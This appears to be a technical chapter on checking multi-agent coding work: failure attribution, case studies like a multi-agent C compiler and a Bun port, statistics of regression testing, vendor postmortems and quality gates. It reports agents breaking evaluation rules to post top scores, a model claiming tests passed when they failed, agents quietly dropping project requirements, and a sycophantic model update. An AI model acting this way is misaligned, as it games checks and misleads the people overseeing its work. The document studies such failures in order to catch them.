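Later papers define the correct answer by asking what would have happened otherwise. In the notation of *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), Z(τ) = 1 means that trajectory τ failed. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. That step is a decisive error if

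Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Several steps can satisfy this condition, and the root cause is the earliest of them. At the clinic, a correct reminder query would have prevented the unwanted emails. So would clear instructions from the main agent about how the database represents cancelled appointments. The instructions came first, so by this definition the failure was the main agent's, although the symptom appeared in the reminder subagent's code.

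*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agent accuracy, the share of failures for which a method names the right agent, from step accuracy, the share for which it finds the exact step. In a run of 60 steps divided equally among three agents, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in 60 chance of naming the right step. Even when a method names the right agent, someone may still have to read that agent's 20 steps to find the one at fault.

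Benchmarks also differ in which agent they hold responsible for an error. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the definition above, the error belongs to the agent that invented the fact. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns it to the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker missed the error. Scores on benchmarks with different rules are therefore not comparable.

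The test sets can be small, too. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) used 184 failed trajectories, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a method that is right half the time. Differences of a few points between methods could easily be due to chance.

Builders most need help with long runs, but *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods often give shallow answers and get worse as trajectories grow. That conclusion favors the rival method *DCFA* proposes. However, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the visible symptom may result from a much earlier error, which is a difficulty for any method.

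Models are better at naming the kind of failure. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best of four automated judges agreed with human category labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. That level of agreement is useful for sorting many failures, but it doesn't measure whether a judge can find the step that caused one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out faults in the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent, since an outdated test file or missing permission can make correct work look wrong. The reviewer reruns the same code with one thing changed, such as the machine, to see whether the failure remains. The record should keep the cause a model proposes separate from the cause a person has signed off on. If the evidence fits several causes, the verdict should be "unresolved".

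The clinic can use a model's answer as a lead and test it. Someone corrects the suspected step and reruns the project from there several times, because an agent's results vary between runs. If the failure disappears, the step was a decisive error, though there may be an earlier one.

### Three groups of agents and the checks on their work

The C compiler, Cursor's experiments and the Bun port are among the best-documented projects built by many agents. The table includes Cursor's later experiment of building a database from SQLite's manual because its checks differed so much from those on Cursor's browser.

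| Project | Compared with | Reviewed by | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Compiler test suites; GCC | Automated tests; an agent that criticised the design; Carlini | Dependence on GCC for 16-bit code; a buggy assembler and linker; slow output |
| Cursor's browser | Web standards; reference screenshots | A judge agent, which Cursor later removed | Public code that did not compile; unwanted dependencies; JavaScript switched off |
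| Cursor's SQLite | Hidden tests with millions of queries | Agents with different views of the work; Cursor's staff | Differences in code size that the tests did not measure |
| Bun in Rust | The old Zig code and its test suite | At least two agents per implementing agent; Sumner | 19 known regressions, all since fixed |

Carlini's agents worked for two weeks in early 2026 at a cost of just under $20,000. No main agent reviewed their work. Each agent chose a task, merged its own changes and moved on, so the tests had to do nearly all the checking. To save time, an agent could run a fixed 10% sample of the tests, with different samples for different agents. Sixteen independent samples would together cover about 81% of the suite, so a full run is still necessary.

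The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and built a working Linux kernel. But late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini added stricter automated checks on each change. The agents never got the compiler to produce 16-bit start-up code small enough for Linux on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that part. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would not reveal the call to GCC. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

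The agents that worked on Cursor's browser had a less exact reference to check against. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Willison's interview with Lin, adds that they had copies of the web standards and compared their pages with reference screenshots.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes tried to compile the public code and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). embedding-shapes also tried the last 100 commits, and none compiled cleanly. Cursor had deliberately allowed small errors because requiring every commit to be correct slowed all the agents down. Lin later concluded that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent repairs a snapshot before release.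 The announcement did not identify a working version.

A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser slowly loading Wikipedia and other sites. One agent had turned off JavaScript while others were still building its engine. Another had brought in an outside JavaScript engine as a stopgap, although the goal was to build the browser from scratch. Both decisions belong in a return's `assumptions` or `not_done` list, where a planner could question them.

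Cursor presented the browser as an experiment, and its chief executive claimed only that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (Software Improvement Group, 2026) rated the browser's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced the rating, but the tool measures maintainability, which screenshots could not have done.

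For the SQLite project, the agents didn't know the hidden tests existed. Some reviewing agents received a worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the code. Lin reports that no single view caught everything, but that they complemented one another. He suspects these reviews did much to keep quality up, but doesn't report measuring their effect separately.

With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old and new harnesses both eventually passed the whole test suite. The old one needed 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one 9,908, a difference the tests did not measure.

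The Bun port had the strongest reference to check against, because a working version already existed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the port took 11 days. The reviewing agents saw each change without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled cleanly but freed memory another library was still using. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and confirmed that the tests weren't being skipped.

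On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions, but it still missed regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs code inside an `assert`, while Rust removes code inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds. One such piece of code updated the development server. With that code removed, the server failed in some projects, although the debug build worked. A reviewer who compares the Zig and Rust versions line by line can easily approve this code because the lines match.

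The clinic has no older cancellation page or equivalent of GCC to compare against. Its situation is most like that of Cursor's browser project, which had written standards and pictures of the desired result. The clinic therefore relies more than the Bun team did on its acceptance criteria and on someone trying the merged website.

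## Testing a new version of the agent before release

The vendor that sells the clinic its agent has to check for regressions with every update, even when the model hasn't changed.

### How an agent gets worse while its model stays the same

The harness determines what the model reads at every step, so a change to it can remove information the model needs. For example, if the vendor shortens database results to save tokens, the agent may no longer see the column that marks an appointment as cancelled. The harness's software tests still pass because every function in it still works.

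*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* measured the effects of changing only the harness. The researchers ran each of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so nobody could update it unnoticed.

The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant trend over time. The best score, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23%. Average token use per task rose from 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and newer releases took 18% more turns. These two increases compound because the harness resends the whole history at every turn.

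Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after version 0.1.4. Both solved 26% of the tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. The researchers traced the increase to two changes, one to the tools that search the code and one to the way the model receives tool output. Like the two releases mentioned earlier, version 0.1.5 had passed all of the project's automated checks.

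The scores of single releases are imprecise, because two runs of the same release on the same task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. At that rate, chance alone would give each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 10 points. The actual difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but two runs per task are too few to identify them reliably. The study also used one fairly weak model with a limit of ten minutes per task. A stronger model might benefit more from the newer features.

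Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context were most often associated with worse results. A vendor with a small testing budget could save its largest tests for these changes.

### Comparing two versions

1. Freeze the current version as the baseline. Record its model, prompts, tool descriptions, harness version and settings, and keep it in working order.
2. Build a suite from failures that users have reported and from tasks that they set often. Give each task a clean starting state and a final-state check.
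3. Before running anything, write down the measures, the largest fall that would be tolerable, and the number of runs.
4. Run both versions several times on every task, alternating between them.
5. Compare success, policy violations, cost and tool calls separately.
6. Read the trajectories on tasks where the results changed, and a few where they didn't.
7. Add any new kind of failure to the suite.

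Running the baseline again is better than relying on last month's scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out that a provider can change the software, load and routing behind a hosted model at any time. Alternating runs of the two versions exposes both to the same conditions. If an evaluator scores the runs, the vendor should also keep the evaluator unchanged and allow for its errors. At the error rates assumed earlier, a true fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of 6.8 points.

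For step 2, *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to find common tasks. The team asked programmers to describe the work they had done that day or the day before. The team also grouped anonymised summaries of real conversations with a coding assistant and wrote tasks for the large groups that their suite didn't cover. A suite built only from past failures would omit ordinary work that has never gone wrong but that a new version can break.

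In step 5, runs that break the rules should count as failures before anyone compares scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A new version could therefore look better because it breaks such rules more often.

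In the Qwen Code study, failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, so a new version that fails more often than the old one will also tend to cost more. To check whether the agent has become more expensive when it succeeds, testers can compare the cost of each version's successful runs on the same task.

When a release combines a new model with a new prompt, the vendor should also test each change alone. Otherwise a better model can hide a worse prompt, and the vendor will keep both.

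### Tasks the agent should keep doing and tasks it can't do yet

One test suite should check that the agent keeps its existing abilities. It contains tasks that the current version nearly always completes, such as booking, cancelling and refunding, and the score should stay close to 100%. A second suite should measure new abilities with tasks that the current version mostly fails. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations makes the same distinction and suggests moving tasks from the second suite to the first once the agent completes them reliably.

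A combined average can hide a regression. If a new version solves ten more difficult programming tasks but fails five booking tasks that the old version solved, its average rises, but it is a worse agent for a clinic that uses it to book appointments. Tasks that no version can solve don't help detect regressions, because a new version can't do worse on them.

Success on repeated attempts also has two measures. For a task that the agent completed c times in m runs,

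pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The suite's score is the average over its tasks. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If the agent cancels an appointment correctly in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include at least one success.

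*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Its pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance of solving it all five times, was 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. But the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The vendor therefore can't calculate consistency from the average and has to repeat each task.

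Pass^k suits the guarding suite because each patient needs the cancellation to work the first time. Pass@k is useful when a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, as hidden tests can for code. Pass@k is misleading for refunds because a failed attempt may already have paid the wrong person.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. A vendor that ran the benchmark once before an update and once after could therefore see a gain or loss of several points even if the update had no effect on performance.

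Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Setting it to zero should make repeated runs identical, but small numerical differences between calculations on the server still affect the result. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run edited the wrong place and failed, while the second searched more widely and succeeded.

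Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. In one harness, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. If a vendor tests at zero but releases at the usual setting, its test scores may not reflect the performance customers get.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied variation on one task in more depth, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When three runs of one combination were compared with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Two versions of one agent may well be more alike than these different agents were.

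The best of three rule-abiding results, chosen on a separate evaluation set, was reliably a better program than the result of a single attempt. Someone who needs one good result can therefore manage with a few runs, but the vendor needs many more to learn which version of the agent is better.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the current version succeeds 90% of the time and the vendor wants to detect a fall to 80%. The vendor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants the test's power, its chance of detecting the fall if it is real, to be 90%.

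If the 90% is a fixed requirement, or known from thousands of runs, only the new version needs testing. The success rate observed in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.3/√n when the true rate p is 90% and 0.4/√n when it is 80%. The pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations below 90% to keep false alarms at 5%. It must also lie 1.282 standard deviations above 80% to detect the fall nine times in ten. Both conditions hold at once when

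0.90 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n = 0.80 + 1.282 × 0.4/√n.

This gives √n = (0.494 + 0.513)/0.10, so n is about 102. The pass mark is about 85%, so the version fails if it succeeds in 86 or fewer of the 102 runs.

If the vendor has to measure both versions, both results contain chance variation. With p₁ for the old rate, p₂ for the new one and δ for the fall, each version needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

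= 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01,

or about 215 runs. Smaller falls soon become expensive to detect:

| Fall in success rate | Runs of the new version, fixed baseline | Runs of each version, both measured |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 102 | 215 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 746 |
| 90% to 88% | 2,070 | 4,188 |

Running Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents 430 times would cost between $190 and $470, at 45 cents to $1.10 per request. Anthropic's harness spent $125 building one audio workstation, and 430 runs at that price would cost about $54,000. A vendor can't afford 430 runs of work that takes hours, so it has to run many short tasks and read a few long trajectories closely. The short tasks will miss faults that only appear late in a run, for instance after the harness has compacted the history several times. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, but haven't measured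 this.

The formula treats each run as an independent sample of what users ask for. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks give less information about users' work than one run on each of 200 tasks, because 20 tasks may leave out whole kinds of request. If the vendor only wants to compare the versions on a fixed suite, the formula somewhat overestimates the variation between runs, because tasks that always succeed or always fail add none. It predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points for DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% score, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. Even so, they calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference typically requires running each version through all 500 tasks nine times.

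Testing several measures raises the risk of a false alarm. If four independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of measures, though detecting a real regression then takes more runs. A serious policy violation is a reason to read the trajectory even when the increase is not statistically significant, as with one unauthorised refund in 215 runs.

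### Comparing the versions task by task

Running both versions on the same tasks removes some of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. If each version attempts every task once, the difference in how many they complete depends only on the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.

Let ψ be the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. The number of tasks needed is approximately

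n = (1.645√ψ + 1.282√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Suppose only the old version succeeds on 13% of the tasks, and only the new one on 3%. The success rate has then fallen by 10 points, and ψ is 0.16. Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed from 215 to about 134. If successes were unrelated between versions, ψ would be 0.26 and pairing would not reduce the number.

With several runs per task, the vendor can subtract the old version's success rate from the new one's on each task and analyse the differences. These differences also show which tasks' trajectories to read in step 6. A task that fell from five successes in five runs to one is a good place to start, because the old trajectories show how the agent used to complete it.

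### When the evidence is insufficient

A small test that finds no significant drop in an agent's success rate is weak evidence that the rate did not drop. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. If a version must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs (90%), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% over 200 runs is just enough for a pass.

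Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions returns "fail" only if the observed fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall worth detecting. This makes the test less likely to catch a real fall than the accompanying theorem implies. If the smallest fall worth detecting is 10 points and the true fall is exactly that, the observed fall will be below 10 about half the time. With 215 runs of each version, the rule would then return "fail" in about 50% of tests, "inconclusive" in 40% and "pass" in 10%, although according to the theorem it should return "fail" in 90%.

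Calculating an interval for the fall in the success rate avoids this problem. Suppose the old version succeeds in 194 of 215 runs and the new one in 183. The observed fall is 5.1 points, and the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a fall of 10.3. If the vendor won't accept a fall of 10 points, the result is inconclusive, because both no change and an unacceptable fall remain plausible. The new version should pass only if the whole interval lies below the vendor's limit, and fail if the whole interval lies above zero. If the whole interval lies between zero and the limit, the new version is slightly but measurably worse, and a person has to decide whether its advantages justify that.

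The vendor can add runs after an inconclusive result, but repeating an ordinary test after every few runs and stopping at the first significant result produces far more than 5% false alarms. Sequential testing allows for such repeated looks. In the version Bhardwaj uses, each run changes a running total according to how well it fits the two possible success rates, 80% and 90%:

- a success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118
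- a failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693

Testing stops with a pass when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, and with a fail when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. An agent therefore passes if its first 20 runs all succeed, and fails if its first five all fail. On average the test takes about 54 runs at either success rate, roughly half the 102 runs of the fixed test. (Bhardwaj's example gives 34 runs for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the formula printed with it gives 54.) Some tests will take much longer, so the vendor needs to set a maximum number of runs, after which the verdict is inconclusive.

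### AgentAssay's claims about cost

Bhardwaj also claims that *AgentAssay* reduces testing costs by 78% to 100% with the same statistical guarantees. The evidence, which comes from four models and three kinds of task, doesn't support so large a claim.

The 78% saving comes from sequential testing, which stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. Every agent in this experiment passed every run, so the running total fell by the same amount each time and always reached the limit on run 22. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need more than twice as many runs.

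The 100% saving comes from analysing existing trajectories, which requires no model calls. This works for questions such as whether recorded runs broke a rule. But a new version has no recorded runs yet, and by one of the paper's theorems, regression testing needs new runs of the version under test. The full saving is therefore unavailable when comparing a new version with the old one before release.

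A third technique, called behavioural fingerprinting, turns each trajectory into 14 numbers that describe features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. Bhardwaj reports that this technique detected changes in 86% of tests, while comparing success rates detected none. Success rates had not fallen in these tests, and experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation, so it is not yet known how many of the detections were useful warnings and how many were false alarms.

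The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, compared with hundreds of thousands per task in Qwen Code. Fingerprints are still a sensible idea, because tool calls and token counts vary in ways that a yes-or-no result can't record, and a sudden change in them can point a person to trajectories worth reading. But fingerprints don't justify running fewer tests of whether the agent succeeds.

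### Planting faults and reading trajectories

Developers can test a release check by giving it a version of the agent they know is worse. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this with a system that uses GPT-4.1 to route support tickets to departments. One damaged prompt skewed the choice of department, and another removed important safety rules. Maiorano ran each prompt on 60 tickets from each of two collections, and the automated check rejected all four combinations.

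Removing the safety rules was easy to detect, since the share of answers that complied with policy fell from 97% to zero on one collection and from 93% to zero on the other. The skewed prompt was harder to detect because it changed the quality scores on the second collection by only one to three points, and with 60 tickets, a single ticket accounts for 1.7 points. A check that rejects a version over one or two tickets will probably reject many harmless versions too. Maiorano reports no results for a harmless change, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A vendor can measure its own rate by submitting the frozen baseline several times as if it were a new version and counting the rejections, all of which would be false alarms.

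Maiorano's tables also show a regression that nobody introduced on purpose. A revised prompt made the system faster and left its routing accuracy about the same, but compliance with policy fell by about eight points on both collections, from 97% to 89% and from 96% to 88%, over 600 tickets each. The skewed prompt caused an equally large fall on the first collection. Maiorano's discussion of the revision covers speed, routing and overall success, which changed little. Anyone who checked only those figures would have missed the fall in compliance and released the revision.

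*AgentLens* is designed for reading trajectories. Its published suite has 16 coding scenarios. The agent performs each one twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a rude one, which gives 32 trajectories per version. Programs check the final state where they can. An evaluator scores five other aspects: the result, instruction following, avoidable mistakes, tool use, and how pleasant the agent is to work with. For each score, it writes a review that links to the evidence in the trajectory. It can also compare two agents side by side. The developers use the system every night to look for regressions in their own coding agent.

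The reviews can show changes that a success rate doesn't measure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, seven of 32 reviews criticised unreliable testing or reporting, including final reports in which the model said tests had passed when the trajectory recorded failures. The vendor would want to know if a new version did this more often, even if its code was no worse.

With 32 runs of each version, an unpaired comparison would reliably detect a fall from a 90% success rate only if the rate dropped to about 60% or lower. The five scores rise and fall together, so they add less information than five independent scores would. Across 15 systems, the correlation between the scores for avoidable mistakes and pleasantness was 0.96. Podivilov and colleagues haven't yet formally measured how well the evaluator agrees with people. The vendor can use a nightly run of this size to get early warning and explain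 what changed, but still needs a larger comparison before a release.

### Releases that got through

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's postmortem, the standard evaluations had looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

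Running the same evaluations again would not have helped, because none of them measured the property that got worse. Users in the trial may even have preferred the update, since people often like flattery. The testers' unease was a reason to read conversations and write a new test before the release.

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers, although Anthropic had not deliberately changed the model. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. After a routine load-balancing change, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. According to Anthropic's postmortem, its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

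The early stage would have been almost impossible to detect by comparing success rates. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a 90% success rate would have fallen only to 89.3%, a drop that takes about 31,000 runs of each version to detect. Comparing results across groups of servers would have been more sensitive, since the affected servers would have stood out.

In a third case, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes it made to the harness in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but kept clearing it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. The third, an instruction to write more briefly, made the agent's code worse.

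The bug that wrongly cleared old reasoning had passed code reviews and automated tests. A suite that starts every task in a fresh session could not have found it, because it appeared only after a pause of more than an hour. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from the instruction to be brief. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 90% to 87%, detecting it takes about 1,900 runs of each version on tasks that the instruction affects.

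## Combining the checks into a quality gate

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful got past code review and automated tests. Another check would have caught it only if it covered sessions left idle for over an hour. Every added check also costs money and may block good work. Building a quality gate means deciding which checks to run, where and in what order, and what happens after each result.

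### Where the checks go and what follows a failure

If the agent breaks the calendar page, the clinic can restore yesterday's code, but it can't take back an email to 300 patients. Checks on refunds, emails and deletions therefore have to run before the agent acts. Most checks on code can wait until a piece of work is ready.

| Point in the run | Checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action that is hard to undo | Rules on the proposed call; the patient's confirmation | Block it and give the reason; ask the receptionist if the rule is unclear |
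| When a subagent returns its work | Form of the return; hidden tests; a rerun of the riskiest claim | Send it back with the name of the failing test |
| After a merge | The whole test suite; a test that crosses several features | Restore the last version that passed, then repair |
| At the end | All tests on a clean copy; the evaluator; a person who tries the site | Repair, and ask a person after about three failed rounds |

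Work should continue only if every required check has run and passed, so a check that crashed counts as a failure. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness in which the worker can criticise and revise its own output any number of times, but a step ends only on a signal that the worker can't control.

Repair is suitable when a check can identify the fault and it affects only the working copy. A rollback is better when other work is about to build on the faulty version. A person has to decide when checks give conflicting results, or when the agent lacks information that only the clinic has.

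*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* adds the option of rewriting a risky call as a dry run. Before deleting old appointments, the clinic's agent would list the rows it was going to delete. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes that agents quit when they lack confidence. Quitting is a useful extra trigger for calling a person, but it won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong.

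A gate for releasing a new version of an agent needs similar verdicts. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant. A version must complete 80% of its test tasks, keep the context of a conversation in 90% of cases, pass 95% of safety tests and cite evidence in 80% of the answers that need it. It must also answer within 15 seconds in 95% of cases. The gate promotes a version that meets all five targets, rejects one with any score below 70% of its target, and holds any other version for an engineer.

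Over 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, both because they had stopped citing evidence. It would have promoted both if it hadn't checked for citations. But the 70% rule is too lenient for safety, since a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would only be held for review. The target for completed tasks is also loose. The assistant normally completed 92–95% of them, so a version could drop 12 points and still be promoted.

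### Guarding the steps that change something

An agent that stops for approval at every step is of little use. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps where approval matters most. They divided the tool calls in τ-bench into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only look something up. They then compared the number of each kind in a run with the number in a correct solution.

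For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the figures were 65% and 1%. Changes made up only 14–18% of all steps.

The contrast comes partly from the benchmark, which judges success largely by the final state of the database, so an unwanted change will nearly always fail the test, while an unnecessary lookup can't. Skipping a necessary lookup can still lead the agent to make the wrong change later. The study is therefore better evidence for where to put the check than for where agents make mistakes.

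In SABER, a second model checks each proposed call. If the call would change something, the model describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm. SABER also repeats the relevant policy to the agent and keeps old material from crowding the context. The table gives success rates without and with SABER, on the original tasks and on a version of them in which Cuadron and colleagues corrected faulty answers and unclear instructions.

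| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The gains are large for the weakest model and uneven for the others. GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones, so much of the 17-point gain seems to depend on faulty tasks. For Qwen on the corrected airline tasks, confirmation and reminders each added about 10 points alone and about 20 together. On retail tasks, either one alone did slightly better than the two combined.

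A language model played the user who confirmed the changes. It had a clear goal and read every question, whereas a patient in a hurry may tap "yes" without reading. Confirmation also can't stop a change that the patient wants but the policy forbids. A patient who cancelled ten minutes before her appointment will confirm her refund, so the clinic still needs its 24-hour rule.

### Cheap and certain checks first

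Suppose a gate stops at the first failure. Check A costs c_A per piece of work and rejects a share q_A of the pieces, check B has the values c_B and q_B, and their verdicts are unrelated. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B on average, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A. A should go first if

c_A / q_A < c_B / q_B,

which means that the check with the lowest cost per rejection comes first.

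If a test run costs about a tenth of a cent, as in BOBA-Bench, and rejects 3% of the work, each rejection costs about 3 cents. If an evaluator costs about $3.50 per check, as Anthropic's did, and rejects 8% of the work, each rejection costs about $44. The tests should clearly go first, but running them first saves only 30 of 1,000 evaluator runs, or about $105 out of $3,500.

The better reason to run tests first is that their results are more certain. A failing test usually fails again when rerun, and the worker can see from the failure what to repair. The evaluator then gets a page that at least works, and can concentrate on faults that no test covers. The evaluator's approval should never overrule a failed test. If the test looks wrong, a person decides whether to change it.

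### One gate and 1,000 pieces of work

Suppose 1,000 pieces of work reach the gate, and 50 of them are faulty. The tests catch 60% of the faulty pieces, the rules 30% and the evaluator 70%. The tests and rules never reject good work, while the evaluator rejects 5% of it. These rates are illustrative.

| Checks so far | Faulty pieces left if misses are independent | Faulty pieces left if the checks catch the same faults |
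|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Tests | 20 | 20 |
| Tests and rules | 14 | 20 |
| Tests, rules and evaluator | 4.2 | 15 |

In the middle column, each check catches its usual share of the remaining faults, so the number that gets through is 50 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3. In the right-hand column, the tests have already caught everything the rules would catch, and the evaluator adds only 5 faults to the tests' 30. In the best case, each check would catch what the others miss, and nothing would get through. The same three catch rates can therefore leave anywhere from 0 to 15 faults undetected.

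The evaluator also rejects about 48 of the 950 good pieces. Only about 10 of the 57 pieces it rejects in the independent case are faulty, as are about 5 of the 52 or 53 it rejects in the other case. A rejection by the evaluator alone should therefore lead to a repair attempt or a second look rather than a rollback. Coding agents in BOBA-Bench coped well with occasional false rejections.

If a gate stops at the first failure, its results don't show how much the checks overlap, because the later checks never run on work that an earlier one rejected. The clinic can measure the overlap by running every check on every planted fault and counting the faults that all of them miss.

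On 60 test cases, Maiorano's gate and an AI judge agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13. The gate caught slow answers and requests sent to the wrong component, which the judge couldn't detect from the text. The judge caught poor content that the gate missed. Low agreement is good only if the faults each check reports are real, so someone has to inspect the disagreements.

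*A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) shows that a check can miss most bugs when the two programs it compares share the same mistake. The check accepted two versions of a small program if their outputs matched. When a model wrote the second version without seeing the first, the check caught all 138 planted bugs. When both versions contained the same bug, it missed 129. Checks based on quantities that must stay constant missed only 10. Similarly, if the clinic's agent misreads "cancel" and writes both the page and its tests, the page will pass despite the error.

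### False alarms over a long run

A false-alarm rate that looks harmless for one check becomes a problem in a long run. If each check has a 1% chance of rejecting good work and a faultless run goes through 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one stop is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average the run stops twice. To keep the chance of any stop below 5%, each check could raise a false alarm at most about once in 3,900 times.

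One remedy is to check fewer steps. If 16% of the 200 steps change something and only those get the uncertain check, the number of checks falls to 32 and the chance of a stop to about 28%. Another remedy is to repeat a failed check before stopping. A false alarm would then need two errors in a row, and if those errors were independent, the chance of a stop over 200 checks would fall to 2%. But an evaluator that misread a good page once will often misread it again, so the real improvement is smaller.

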